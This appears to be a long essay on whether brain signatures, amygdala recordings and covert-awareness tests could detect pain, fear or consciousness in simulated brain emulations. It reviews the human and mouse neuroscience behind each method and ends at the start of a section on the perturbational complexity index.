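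Wager and colleagues gave the fourth group remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid. At its highest concentration, it reduced the score by 53 per cent, whether or not people knew they were receiving it. Placebos can also reduce the pain people report, but Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2018) found that placebos had very small effects on the score. They concluded that placebos mostly act on brain processes other than those that handle pain signals from the body. Someone could therefore feel noticeably better or worse with little change in the score.

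The score also depends on the cause of the pain. *Comparing neural responses to cutaneous heat and pressure pain in healthy participants* (2025) tested heat and pressure at three intensities and found that strong heat produced the highest scores. A threshold set with heat might therefore miss pain from pressure. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* (2024) found that earlier pain signatures failed to predict how volunteers' faces reacted to painful heat. If an emulation had a high score and a calm face, its developers could not assume that either measure was faulty.

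Long-lasting pain is harder to detect than pain from a few seconds of heat. *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions* (2025) tested signatures based on connections between brain regions in people with fibromyalgia, chronic fatigue or widespread pain. A randomly chosen patient would score higher than a randomly chosen person without the condition only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. This matters for an emulation because a wiring fault could cause pain that lasts the whole run.

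### Pain or salience

André Mouraux and Gian Domenico Iannetti attribute much of the brain activity seen during pain to salience, which is how strongly something attracts attention, rather than to pain itself. In *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* (2018), they point out that sounds, touches and flashes can activate nearly the same regions as painful heat. Researchers often call these regions the "pain matrix". Since stronger pain usually attracts more attention, activity that only reflects salience would still rise and fall with pain ratings.

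*A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the "pain matrix"* tested this by giving 14 volunteers a random mixture of painful, tactile, auditory and visual stimuli. The volunteers rated the four kinds about equally salient. All four produced very similar responses in the thalamus, insula, anterior cingulate cortex and secondary somatosensory cortex, an area that processes touch. The responses were larger when people found the stimuli more salient. In a second experiment, sounds alone activated much the same network if they were unexpected or relevant to a task. *The pain matrix reloaded* (Legrain, Iannetti and colleagues, 2011) suggests that the network detects possible threats to the body, whichever sense they come through.

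Wager replies that pain and other experiences can activate the same region in different patterns. The third group in his study had recently gone through a painful break-up. Looking at a photograph of their ex-partner upset them about as much as the heat did and activated many of the same regions. The score still distinguished the heat from the photographs, and it was no better than chance at telling photographs of an ex-partner from photographs of a friend. Patterns within single regions, including the insula and anterior cingulate, could also distinguish heat from rejection, though less accurately.

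But heartbreak is a form of distress, so a developer would want an alarm to respond to it. The more specific the signature is to physical pain, the more it will miss other kinds of distress.

Mouraux and Iannetti want stricter comparisons, with painless stimuli that are as unpleasant, salient and relevant to behaviour as the painful ones. They also argue that nobody can prove that a response occurs only in pain, because that would require testing every painless situation. Researchers should instead estimate how probable pain is when the response appears, which depends on how often the response appears without pain.

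In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature* (2021), Harrison, Hayen and colleagues, including Wager, reported some of these painless responses. They made breathing difficult for 40 people by adding resistance to the air supply. The score rose during breathlessness and while people waited for it, and both results held in a second group of 19. It rose even more when people in the first group tapped their fingers against their thumbs. Tapping is neither painful nor particularly alarming, so salience does not explain this rise well either. Harrison and colleagues suggest that the signature partly reflects turning bodily sensations into action.

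The experiment had no painful stimulus for comparison, so it is unclear whether any of these responses would have crossed the threshold for pain. Breathlessness is unpleasant enough that an alarm would be useful, but an alarm triggered by tapping would be false. Activity in the dorsal posterior insula, one part of the signature, did not rise in any of the conditions. Harrison and colleagues propose requiring activity there as well as a high overall score to identify pain.

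The dispute continues. The 2026 review *From the Pain Matrix to Functional Networks* describes responses in the pain matrix as highly sensitive to novelty, expectation and attention.

### People born unable to feel pain

If these brain responses required pain, people who have never felt pain should not have them. Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals* by scanning two people with a mutation that disables a sodium channel called Nav1.7. Without this channel, the nerves that normally detect injury do not send the signals that cause pain, although touch remains normal.

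Each person received 24 one-second pokes on the back of the hand from a tip 0.2 millimetres wide. The two pain-free people rated the strength of the sensation at 4.6 out of 10, close to the 4.4 given by four healthy people of similar age. The healthy people also rated it as painful, at 3.2 on average. The pain-free people felt no pain, yet the pokes activated their thalamus, insula, anterior cingulate and secondary somatosensory cortex, and the team found no significant difference in brain activity between the groups.

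This is good evidence that activity in those regions does not require pain. It is weaker evidence that the two groups responded equally, because a comparison of two people with four could miss a sizeable difference. It also doesn't refute the Neurologic Pain Signature, because Salomons and colleagues averaged activity over whole regions and did not apply the signature's weights. The pain-free people might have had low scores on the signature, and calculating those scores would be a useful test.

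An emulation could resemble these people if its touch nerves worked but its pain nerves did not. Activity in its pain matrix would then falsely indicate pain, even if the rest of the brain was accurate.

### Other bad states have their own patterns

A signature for negative emotion offers another reply to the salience objection. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, trained it on brain scans of 121 people looking at unpleasant pictures. In people outside the training group, it separated strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5 per cent accuracy but did not respond to physical pain. If this signature and the pain signature both measured only salience, each should respond to the other's stimuli.

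The pain signature also detects pain inside the body. In *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation in healthy individuals* (2020), scans of 165 people in pain resembled the pain signature about 12 times as strongly as the signature for negative emotion.

In *Common and stimulus-type-specific brain representations of negative affect*, Čeko, Kragel and colleagues (2022) looked for a brain pattern that different bad experiences share. They scanned 55 people during painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures. After each stimulus, people rated how much they wanted to avoid it in future. The team trained five maps together, one for each kind of stimulus and one common to all four.

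The common map predicted ratings for every kind of unpleasant stimulus. For heat, 31 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings was explained only by the common map, 23 per cent only by the heat map, and another 32 per cent by either. The team then tested the maps on new groups totalling 401 people. In one group, the common map responded clearly to unpleasant pictures but hardly at all to pleasant ones. In another, it responded to painful heat but not to warmth. Attention to any strong stimulus is therefore unlikely to fully explain the common map's responses.

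The common map is a better starting point for detecting distress in general than a signature of pain alone. But it did not reliably predict ratings of the sound of a knife scraping a bottle in one of the two new groups that heard it. It also missed recordings of crying and gunshots, which are unpleasant because of what they mean. An emulation could be terrified by a thought or a memory without any change in the map's score.

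### Pain that does not bother the patient

Even accurate predictions of pain ratings would not be enough to detect suffering, because people with pain asymbolia feel pain but do not mind it. Some of them smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them and make little effort to move away.

Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. Nikola Grahek thought they still have the sensation of pain but not its usual unpleasantness. Colin Klein notes that many also fail to react to threats, such as a raised fist, and suggests they have stopped caring about harm to their bodies. On either view, a test that detects only the sensation would give a false positive for suffering.

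Scans of healthy volunteers cannot show whether the signature measures pain's intensity or its unpleasantness. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation on Pain* notes that people's ratings of the two usually correlate above 0.9, and that the original experiments did not separate them. Weights that fit one will therefore fit the other almost as well. Testing asymbolic patients would help, but many of them have damage to the insula, so a low score might only mean that the insula could no longer contribute to the signature's weighted sum.

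Brain damage can also leave the unpleasantness of pain intact. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage to the insula, anterior cingulate, and amygdala* describes a patient who had lost much of three regions that researchers associate with the emotional side of pain. The patient still reported pain, grimaced, cried out and pulled away, sometimes more than other people would. An emulation with faults in the same regions might have a low signature score and still suffer badly.

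Wager's volunteers were in pain, but few people would say they were seriously suffering, since each stimulus lasted 10 seconds and they had agreed to it. Wager told Scientific American that the signature captures only one of many ingredients in a person's report of pain. A score on the signature also cannot show whether someone is conscious, which doctors assess with separate measures of awareness.

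### Turning simulated activity into a scan

An emulation has no blood, so its developers would have to calculate the scan that its activity would have produced in a living brain. This calculation is called a forward model. A simple version has five steps, and each depends on an assumption that could be wrong:

1. Add up the activity in each voxel: zᵥ(t) = Σ |wⱼᵢ| rⱼ(t), for every connection onto a neuron i in voxel v. Here rⱼ is the firing rate of the sending neuron and wⱼᵢ the strength of the connection. This assumes that the emulation has its neurons in the right places and that blood flow follows the input they receive.
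2. Convert the activity into a blood signal: yᵥ(t) = c Σₛ h(s) zᵥ(t − s). The curve h peaks about five seconds after the activity and then fades, while c converts simulated units into scanner units. This assumes that all parts of the brain have the same curve and that twice the activity gives twice the signal.
3. Find the change during the stimulus by fitting yᵥ(t) = aᵥ + bᵥ x(t) + noise, where x(t) is the expected time course of the response and aᵥ is the signal at rest. This assumes that the emulation is not already in pain at rest.
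4. Align the result with the standard brain used for the signature. This assumes that matching locations do matching jobs.
5. Calculate S = Σᵥ kᵥ bᵥ and compare it with a threshold. This assumes that the simulated signal is on the same scale as the real scans.

In the first step, basing the model on neurons' input instead of their firing can reverse the result. If a fault causes too much inhibition in part of the insula, its neurons may stop firing while their input remains high. A model based on input would show a strong signal there, while one based on firing would show none. In the second step, the real response varies between people. Wager and the statistician Martin Lindquist have a grant until 2027 to build personalised models of it.

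The constant c can determine whether a score crosses the pain threshold of 1.40. If simulated warmth scores 0.9, doubling c raises the score to 1.8 and turns the same activity into apparent pain. Harrison and colleagues warn that even real scans provide only relative units. To set c, developers could scan the original person while they were alive, using harmless touches and flashing patterns, and then give the emulation the same stimuli. They would choose the value that made the simulated scans match the real ones. If touch and vision required different values, a single value would not be reliable for the whole brain.

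The third step could hide constant pain. A faulty pathway that never stopped firing would raise the resting signal aᵥ, but might leave the change bᵥ close to zero. Researchers could avoid this by silencing the suspected pathway in a copy of the emulation and using that copy as the resting state. A large difference between the original and the copy would be a reason to investigate, although silencing the pathway might also change other activity.

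A signature could also come from the person whose brain is later emulated. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Decodes the "Brain Fingerprint" of Chronic Pain*, researchers repeatedly scanned people with chronic pain over more than half a year and trained a separate model on each person's reports. These models tracked changes in spontaneous pain from minute to minute and day to day. If the donor had chronic pain, a personal model would probably suit the emulation better than a signature averaged across healthy strangers. The personal model would still depend on the forward model and on how faithfully the emulation copied the donor's brain.

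### Faulty brains and other species

The score is a weighted sum, so very different patterns of activity can produce the same score. Suppose the signature has three voxels with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. Activity changes of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1.5, but so do changes of 0, 5 and 0. The first pattern might come from a normal response to heat, and the second from one region overreacting while the others don't change. A developer should therefore check whether the whole map resembles those of people in pain. An unusual map is a reason to look for a fault, but it doesn't rule out pain, since an abnormal brain may produce pain in an abnormal way.

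Mouraux and Iannetti have the same worry about living patients. They point out that the brains of babies, people under anaesthesia and people with disorders of consciousness can work differently from those of healthy adults, so a marker developed on healthy adults may not be valid for these groups. A half-finished emulation could differ far more from a healthy adult brain. If it lacked the brain's own opioids, for example, its pain might last longer than any pain in the training data.

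A simulated dose of remifentanil would not settle the matter because a lower score might only reflect how the developer had programmed the drug, as with the simulated painkillers for mice.

The human weights are of little use for animals. A mouse has an insula and a thalamus, but its brain does not match a human one voxel by voxel. Researchers could train a new map on mouse scans, but mice cannot rate their pain. The map would have to predict something else, such as the temperature of a hot plate or how often a mouse licks its paw, and would have the same weaknesses as that measure. Researchers can avoid scans in mice by recording individual neurons in the amygdala. The signature cannot be applied to a fly, which has no insula and gets most of its oxygen through air tubes rather than blood.

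## The amygdala as a marker of fear and unpleasantness

The developers of an emulation can read every simulated cell, which is an advantage in the amygdala, a pair of small structures deep in the brain that help an animal respond to threats. In mice, amygdala neurons that respond to pain lie among others that respond to sugar, so a brain scan, which cannot pick out single neurons, might show much the same activity for both.

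Developers could monitor the amygdala's pain-responsive cells to detect unpleasant pain, and the evidence from mice is encouraging. Amygdala activity is a much less reliable sign of fear, because people who have lost their amygdala can still panic.

### Amygdala cells that respond to pain

In 2019 Gregory Corder and colleagues described their search for these cells in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*. They fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice and recorded calcium signals in the basolateral amygdala. The mice moved freely while the team pricked a hind paw with a pin or put drops of painfully hot or cold liquid on it. An accelerometer tracked the quick withdrawal of the paw and the attempts to escape that followed.

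About 24 per cent of the active neurons responded to heat, cold or the pin, a group Corder and colleagues call the nociceptive ensemble. Mice reacted more strongly to stimuli that activated more of the ensemble. But a light touch also activated 18 per cent of it and a firmer touch 31 per cent, so activity in a few of these cells would not show that a mouse was in pain.

Many of these neurons also responded to unpleasant things other than pain, such as a bitter taste, a foul smell or a loud noise. Only about 6 per cent of all recorded neurons responded to the pin, heat or cold and to nothing else the team tried. An alarm based on this smaller group would be more specific to pain, but it would miss some kinds. For instance, the group did not respond to electric shocks, which presumably hurt.

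The ensemble's activity might also fail to reveal lasting pain. After a nerve injury, a light touch activated almost four times as much of the ensemble as before, which is consistent with such injuries making touch painful. The ensemble's activity at rest did not increase significantly, so developers would have to touch the emulation to see the change. But King's experiments suggest that nerve-injured animals are in pain even when nothing touches them.

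### What silencing the cells changed

To find out what the ensemble does, the team used mice engineered so that neurons active during a series of pin pricks would make an artificial receptor. A drug that acts on this receptor then silenced those neurons. The mice noticed painful stimuli and pulled their paws away as before, but they attended to the paw less and tried to escape less often. On a track with painfully hot and cold ends, they entered the painful zones more often and stayed there longer.

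The mice were as cautious as before in a maze that tests anxiety, and they still learned to prefer sugar water, so neither general boldness nor loss of motivation explains the result. Silencing the neurons that responded to light touch had a similar effect in nerve-injured mice. They had strongly avoided a cold chamber, but afterwards they hardly distinguished it from a comfortable one.

This pattern resembles pain asymbolia. However, the experiment silenced neurons that the pin pricks had activated, including those that also respond to other unpleasant things, so it does not show what the pain-only cells do by themselves. Corder and colleagues also say that the ensemble cannot account for the whole experience of pain. They think the ensemble signals to other regions how bad a stimulus is.

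Other connections from the same part of the amygdala have different effects. *Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models* describes experiments in which activating its connections to the prefrontal cortex made animals more sensitive to pain, while activating its connections to the anterior cingulate cortex made pain less aversive. A developer who added up all the activity in an emulated amygdala could therefore mistake relief for pain.

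### Morphine and the cingulate cortex

Corder's laboratory has since studied the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the regions in the human pain signature. Surgeons have sometimes destroyed part of it in people with untreatable chronic pain. The patients usually say the pain is as intense as before but bothers them less.

*Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (Oswell, Rogers et al., 2025) found that a low dose of morphine has a similar effect in mice, reducing licking and guarding of a painful paw without changing reflexes. Removing opioid receptors from the anterior cingulate weakened this effect. In mice with no working opioid receptors anywhere, morphine helped only after the researchers restored the receptors in that region.

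The team also recorded cingulate neurons whose activity predicted when a mouse would lick its injured paw. After a nerve injury that caused lasting pain, the mice licked more, but these neurons responded less at the start of each lick. Morphine restored the response and reduced the licking. An alarm that treated a large response as a sign of pain would be wrong in this case.

Oswell and colleagues then silenced cingulate neurons that have opioid receptors. Nerve-injured mice licked their paws less and reacted less to painful heat and cold, but they were as sensitive to touch as before. In a separate test, the researchers used light to silence the pain-responsive neurons of this type whenever a mouse entered one of two chambers. Injured mice came to prefer that chamber, but uninjured mice did not. This preference suggests that the injured mice felt better with the neurons silenced, whereas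 reduced licking alone might only mean that they had lost the drive to lick.

The final version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Penn Medicine's *Gene therapy 'switch' may offer non-addictive pain relief* (2026) presents the method as a possible treatment for people, though clinical trials are still some way off.

A fault in these cells could also make King's place-preference test unreliable. *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions* describes rats that had lost the cingulate neurons with opioid receptors. They no longer preferred a place where they had received pain relief, although they could still learn to prefer a place where they had received cocaine. Their pain may have stopped bothering them, or it may still have bothered them but relief was no longer rewarding. An emulation with the same fault would show no preference in either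 case, so the test could not reveal whether its pain bothered it.

### Panic without an amygdala

The best-known person without a working amygdala is a woman researchers call S.M. A rare genetic condition, Urbach-Wiethe disease, destroyed both sides of her amygdala in late childhood, according to Medical News Today. Researchers showed her live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and played her frightening films. She never reported more than minimal fear, though she felt other emotions.

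In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and a pair of identical twins with the same damage to inhale air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. All three panicked, although the team had expected little reaction because earlier work had found that the mouse amygdala detects carbon dioxide and produces fear. They gasped and tried to tear off their masks, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), and later described the feeling as completely new to them.

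Carbon dioxide acts on both the body and the brain, so it was unclear which signals had caused the panic. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) gave the twins isoproterenol, an adrenaline-like drug that makes the heart race and acts mainly outside the brain. Both twins became anxious. One had a panic attack, as did 4 of 15 healthy volunteers. The other twin felt no breathlessness, whereas every healthy volunteer did. The amygdala may therefore help people notice changes in their heartbeat and breathing, even though they can panic without it.

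*Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* suggests that an intact amygdala might even restrain panic. The evidence is thin because so few people have this kind of amygdala damage, but it is another reason not to leave out the amygdala in the hope of making an emulation fearless.

An emulation has no lungs, but its brainstem still contains neurons that detect carbon dioxide, and its developers have to give those neurons some input. If they set that input too high, the emulation might feel as if it were suffocating for the entire run. Its amygdala might still show little activity, especially if the amygdala itself was faulty. Checking the simulated signals from the heart, lungs and blood would be a better safeguard than monitoring the amygdala alone.

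Pain can also remain unpleasant without an amygdala, as it did for the patient with damage there and in the insula and anterior cingulate. This seems to conflict with the silencing experiments in mice. Perhaps other circuits take over in the years after the damage, whereas the drug silenced the mouse cells too quickly for that. An emulation copied from a healthy brain would not have had years to adapt either, so a broken amygdala might affect it more like silencing affected the mice than like damage affected the patient.

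### Defensive circuits and felt fear

Researchers disagree about whether the circuits that make an animal freeze or flee also make it feel afraid. LeDoux and Pine (2016), in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, argue that they do not. In their view, the amygdala and other structures below the cortex detect threats and control the body's response, mostly unconsciously. They think the feeling of fear depends on the prefrontal and parietal cortex, which also support attention and working memory, and that the amygdala contributes to it indirectly, for instance by raising arousal.

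They point out that people's reports of fear often match their behaviour and bodily reactions poorly. Pictures of threats shown too briefly to notice can activate people's amygdala and make them sweat, even though they report no fear. The same can happen in people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and respond to things they cannot consciously see. The carbon dioxide experiment also supports their view, since it suggests that people can feel panic without the amygdala.

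LeDoux and Pine think defensive behaviour is a poor guide to what an animal feels, though they do not deny that animals may be conscious. LeDoux (2022) adds in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* that the ability to detect and respond to danger may be older than nervous systems. On this view, activity in a simulated fly's escape neurons is not evidence of fear.

Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, reply that a single "fear generator" produces the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling. A weak threat might activate it enough to make someone sweat but not enough to make them feel afraid, which would explain the results with unnoticed pictures. They also say they know of no one feeling fear without any bodily or behavioural response.

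They reply to the carbon dioxide experiment that the amygdala is only one part of the generator, and that responses to extreme, immediate threats depend more on the periaqueductal gray, a brainstem region the patients still had. They add that the patients kept their behaviour and bodily reactions along with their feelings, whereas if separate systems produced the feelings and the reactions, the patients should have kept only the feelings. This is a fair point, but a theory that can add another region whenever the amygdala turns out to be unnecessary is hard to disprove.

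The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp went further and located the feeling itself mainly in circuits below the cortex, in rats and humans alike. If an emulation can feel at all, the two main views would probably lead to these conclusions:

| What happens in the emulation | LeDoux and Pine | Fanselow and Pennington |
|---|---|---|
| The amygdala fires, but there is no cortex yet | A response to threat without felt fear | Part of a fear response, perhaps with some feeling |
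| The amygdala fires, the emulation tries to flee, and its cortex processes the threat | Fear is likely | Fear is likely |
| The amygdala is quiet, but the periaqueductal gray drives frantic escape | Unclear without looking at the cortex | Panic is likely |
| The amygdala is quiet and the body calm, but the cortex represents a future danger | Anxiety is possible | Fear is unlikely |

The disagreement matters most for a model of only the amygdala and brainstem, which a team might build before attempting the cortex. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that such a model can feel, and a 50 per cent chance that circuits below the cortex are enough for fear. When the amygdala responds strongly to a threat, the probability that the model feels fear would be at most 10 per cent. A team that considers missing distress nine times as bad as a false alarm should pause at about that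 probability.

### Silencing cells in an emulation

A developer could silence any group of cells in an emulation and repeat the run from the same saved state. Live experiments are less precise. Corder's team could silence only the neurons that a pin prick had labelled. In an emulation, a developer could silence just the pain-only cells and leave their neighbours running.

The developer would first have to find those cells, because the wiring map does not label them. Repeating the pin pricks on the emulation would reveal them but might hurt it. The developer could instead record activity in the original mouse's amygdala and match the recorded neurons to the scan. The recording should take place shortly before the scan, since only 11 per cent of the neurons that Corder and colleagues followed across days kept responding to harmful stimuli for more than a week.

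Switching the cells off completely could disturb circuits that depend on their normal background activity. A gentler method is to replace their activity with a recording from an uninjured copy:

rᵢ(t) → rᵢ⁰(t) for every neuron i in the group

Here rᵢ is the neuron's firing in the injured copy and rᵢ⁰ is its firing in the uninjured one. The share of a behaviour that depends on the group is then

D = (Y₁ − Y₂) / (Y₁ − Y₀)

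Y₀ is the amount of the behaviour in the uninjured copy, Y₁ the amount in the injured copy, and Y₂ the amount in the injured copy with the group's activity replaced. Suppose an emulated mouse attends to its paw for 5 seconds when uninjured, 60 seconds when injured and 15 seconds after the replacement. D is then (60 − 15) ÷ (60 − 5), or about 82 per cent. If the same procedure on a random group of equal size reduces the time only to 58 seconds, D is about 4 per cent, so the chosen cells affect this behaviour much more than the random group does.

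The developer should also check that reflexes and the preference for sugar stay the same, as they did in live mice. If replacing the activity has no effect on attending or escape, the emulated circuit probably works differently from the real one, and its activity would be a poor indicator of pain. If replacing it stops all movement, a motor circuit may be at fault. The developer learns something about the model either way, but each run with a simulated injury may cause pain.

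A clear result would show that the cells help cause attending and avoidance, but not which cells produce the feeling, because silencing one group changes activity elsewhere in the brain. When Oswell and colleagues silenced the opioid-sensitive neurons in the cingulate, a light touch to the injured paw activated fewer cells in 14 of the 19 connected regions they examined.

The silencing also would not show that the emulated mouse had any feeling to remove. The short program that avoids squares with low scores would stop avoiding them if someone erased the scores, but would still move normally. LeDoux and Pine could accept every result from an emulated mouse and still say that the silencing had removed only a defensive response.

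If an emulated person said that the pain was still there but no longer bothered them, as patients do after cingulate surgery, this would be better evidence about feeling than any change in a mouse's behaviour. The developer would still have to check that the silencing had not affected the person's memory or speech, since someone who forgets each pain within seconds may also say that nothing is wrong.

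## Unresponsive patients who turn out to be aware

An emulated person could describe their pain only if the model's speech or movement worked. Some patients have a similar problem. After a severe brain injury, a person may open their eyes, sleep and wake, yet never respond to anyone. Doctors call this a vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Brain recordings suggest that some of these patients understand what people say and try to respond. Neurologists call this cognitive motor dissociation, or covert awareness.

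### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds and then to relax. In other trials, they asked her to imagine walking through her house. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that her brain activity matched that of healthy volunteers in both tasks, and that this activity stopped when she was told to relax.

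Not everyone accepted that she was aware, since the word "tennis" might activate movement areas automatically, though such a reaction would probably not last 30 seconds. The editorial *Cogito ergo sum by MRI* (2010) repeats a warning from Parashkev Nachev and Masud Husain that brain activation alone does not prove the behaviour that normally goes with it. In The Psychologist, the neurologist Lionel Naccache asked why a conscious patient with apparently undamaged motor pathways would never move on purpose.

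Martin Monti and colleagues found similar responses in 4 of 23 vegetative patients in 2010. They also asked one patient questions about his family, with one kind of imagery standing for "yes" and the other for "no". He answered five of six correctly, and the scan showed no clear answer to the sixth. This is better evidence than the original experiment because a question about a father's name does not mention tennis or houses. To produce the right pattern, the patient had to understand the question, know the answer and remember which imagery stood for it. Guessing would give five correct answers in a row about 3 per cent of the time.

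Scanners are expensive and hard to use in intensive care, so Jan Claassen and colleagues (2019) used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They told 104 patients with recent brain injuries to keep opening and closing one hand, then to stop. None visibly obeyed, but a machine-learning program detected a brain response to the commands in 16 of them, according to NEJM Journal Watch. HealthDay (2019) reports that a year later, 44 per cent of the patients who had shown a response could look after themselves for at least eight hours, compared with 14 per cent of the others. The program therefore detected something medically important, although patients with less brain damage might both pass the test and recover better.

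### How often the tests miss people

In the largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) tested 353 adults at six centres with fMRI, EEG or both. At the bedside, 241 of them neither followed commands nor spoke intelligibly, yet 60 of these (25 per cent) followed commands covertly. Some of the 241 had shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Of the 140 diagnosed as being in a coma or vegetative state, 20 per cent followed commands covertly.

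The centres gave the same tests to 112 patients who visibly followed commands or spoke. The tests detected a response in only 43 of them (38 per cent) and missed the other 69.

| Tests used | Detected among patients with no visible response to commands | Detected among visibly responsive patients |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
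| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

One reason for the misses is that the tasks are hard. According to Scientific American's *1 in 4 Unresponsive People with Brain Injuries May Be Conscious*, patients heard each command repeated for 15 to 30 seconds, over six to eight sessions, and had to respond throughout. Nicholas Schiff, one of the researchers, tried the task in the scanner and found it difficult. When the centres first tested their methods on small groups of healthy volunteers, they detected a response in 70 to 100 per cent of them. The centres also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false alarms, which made misses more likely.

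A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a patient cannot follow commands. If the tests never gave a false alarm, a sensitivity of 38 per cent would give a negative result a likelihood ratio of 0.62, which would lower a 50 per cent probability that a patient can follow commands only to 38 per cent. If the tests were equally sensitive in unresponsive patients, the 60 positive results would imply that about 156 of the 241 could follow commands. More than half of the 181 patients who tested negative would then be aware. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the sensitivity in unresponsive patients, and some of the 60 positive results may be false alarms.

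In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026), a specialist in palliative care for brain-injured patients, describes a woman who failed a similar imagery test. After she recovered enough to communicate, she said that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

The estimate of 25 per cent is uncertain. The centres studied the patients they could recruit, not a random sample, and the share with covert awareness ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres. When patients had both fMRI and EEG, the two tests agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may have fluctuated between sessions, or that the tests may measure different abilities.

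### A disputed positive result

Damian Cruse and colleagues reported in 2011 that they had used EEG to detect covert awareness in 3 of 16 vegetative patients. They asked the patients to imagine moving their right hand in some blocks of trials and their toes in others. They then trained a program on some of the recordings to distinguish the two kinds of trial, and tested it on the rest.

Cruse's team shared the data with a group that included Schiff. In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues argue that the original statistics wrongly treated the trials as independent. A patient's muscle tension and alertness drift slowly, so trials recorded close together resemble one another whatever the patient is imagining. A program can therefore appear to detect imagined movement when it is only detecting this drift. In two of the three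 patients, accuracy fell to chance or below when the program compared blocks recorded further apart.

After allowing for these problems, the reanalysis found a statistically significant result in only one patient, and that result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of people tested. Without this correction, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate has a 56 per cent chance of giving at least one false positive among 16 people. None of the patients showed the weakening of certain brain rhythms that healthy volunteers produce when they imagine moving.

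Goldfine and colleagues say that the method provides no convincing evidence that the three patients were aware, but they do not claim that the patients were unaware. Cruse's team replied that a simpler method it had since developed answers many of the objections. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) asked a man who had been in a vegetative state for 12 years to try to move each hand, with rests in between.

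The reanalysis is a persuasive criticism of the 2011 method. The method's statistical assumptions generally held for healthy volunteers but failed for injured patients, so a test that works on a healthy brain may give false alarms on a faulty emulation. An emulation has no real muscles to contaminate the recording, but a loop of neurons that slowly becomes more active could cause the same kind of error. A developer could prevent this by reloading the same saved state before every trial.

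### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) does not ask the patient to do anything. Researchers stimulate the cortex directly and measure how complicated the response is. The 2026 expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains that this avoids the damaged senses and motor pathways that can make an aware patient fail other tests. The calculation has five steps:

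1. **Stimulate.** A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that makes neurons in one patch of cortex fire.
2. **Record.** EEG records the next 300 milliseconds, and software estimates where in the cortex the activity arose. Researchers average the responses to many pulses.
3. **Simplify.** The software makes a grid with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment. It enters 1 where the response stands out from the activity before the pulse and 0 everywhere else.
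4. **Compress.** An algorithm related to the one that makes ZIP files counts how many distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the grid.
5. **Compare.** The researchers adjust the count for the size of the grid and the share of 1s, then compare the result with a threshold of 0.31.

The adjustment in the last step is

PCI = c log₂L / (L H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of entries that are 1. If a grid has 1,000 places and 300 moments, and a tenth of its entries are 1, then L is 300,000, H is 0.47, and the score crosses the threshold at about 2,400 patterns. A random grid with the same share of 1s would have about 7,700 patterns and score close to 1.

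If only the stimulated patch responds, or if activity across the whole cortex rises and falls together, the grid compresses easily and the score is low. In an awake person, the activity spreads to distant regions that each respond differently. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* gives a reason to use a pulse instead of only recording spontaneous activity, which can be similar in conscious and unconscious people.

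Researchers first tested the index in 2013 on healthy people who were awake, asleep or under anaesthesia, and on patients with brain injuries. They later set a threshold using 150 people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been conscious. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error. The conscious group included people who had been dreaming or had taken ketamine, an anaesthetic that often leaves people unresponsive but having vivid experiences. The index can therefore detect someone who is conscious but unaware of their surroundings.

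*Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* reports that the index had a sensitivity of 94 per cent in 38 minimally conscious patients, who show slight or intermittent signs of awareness. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports a separate test on 24 patients, in which 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive patients scored above the threshold. These four may have been covertly conscious, or their scores may have been false positives, and no one could tell which from their behaviour.

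A low score is much more informative than a failed command test. If 92 per cent of conscious patients score above the threshold and 90 per cent of unconscious patients score below it, a low score reduces the probability of consciousness from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent.

### Running the index on a simulated brain

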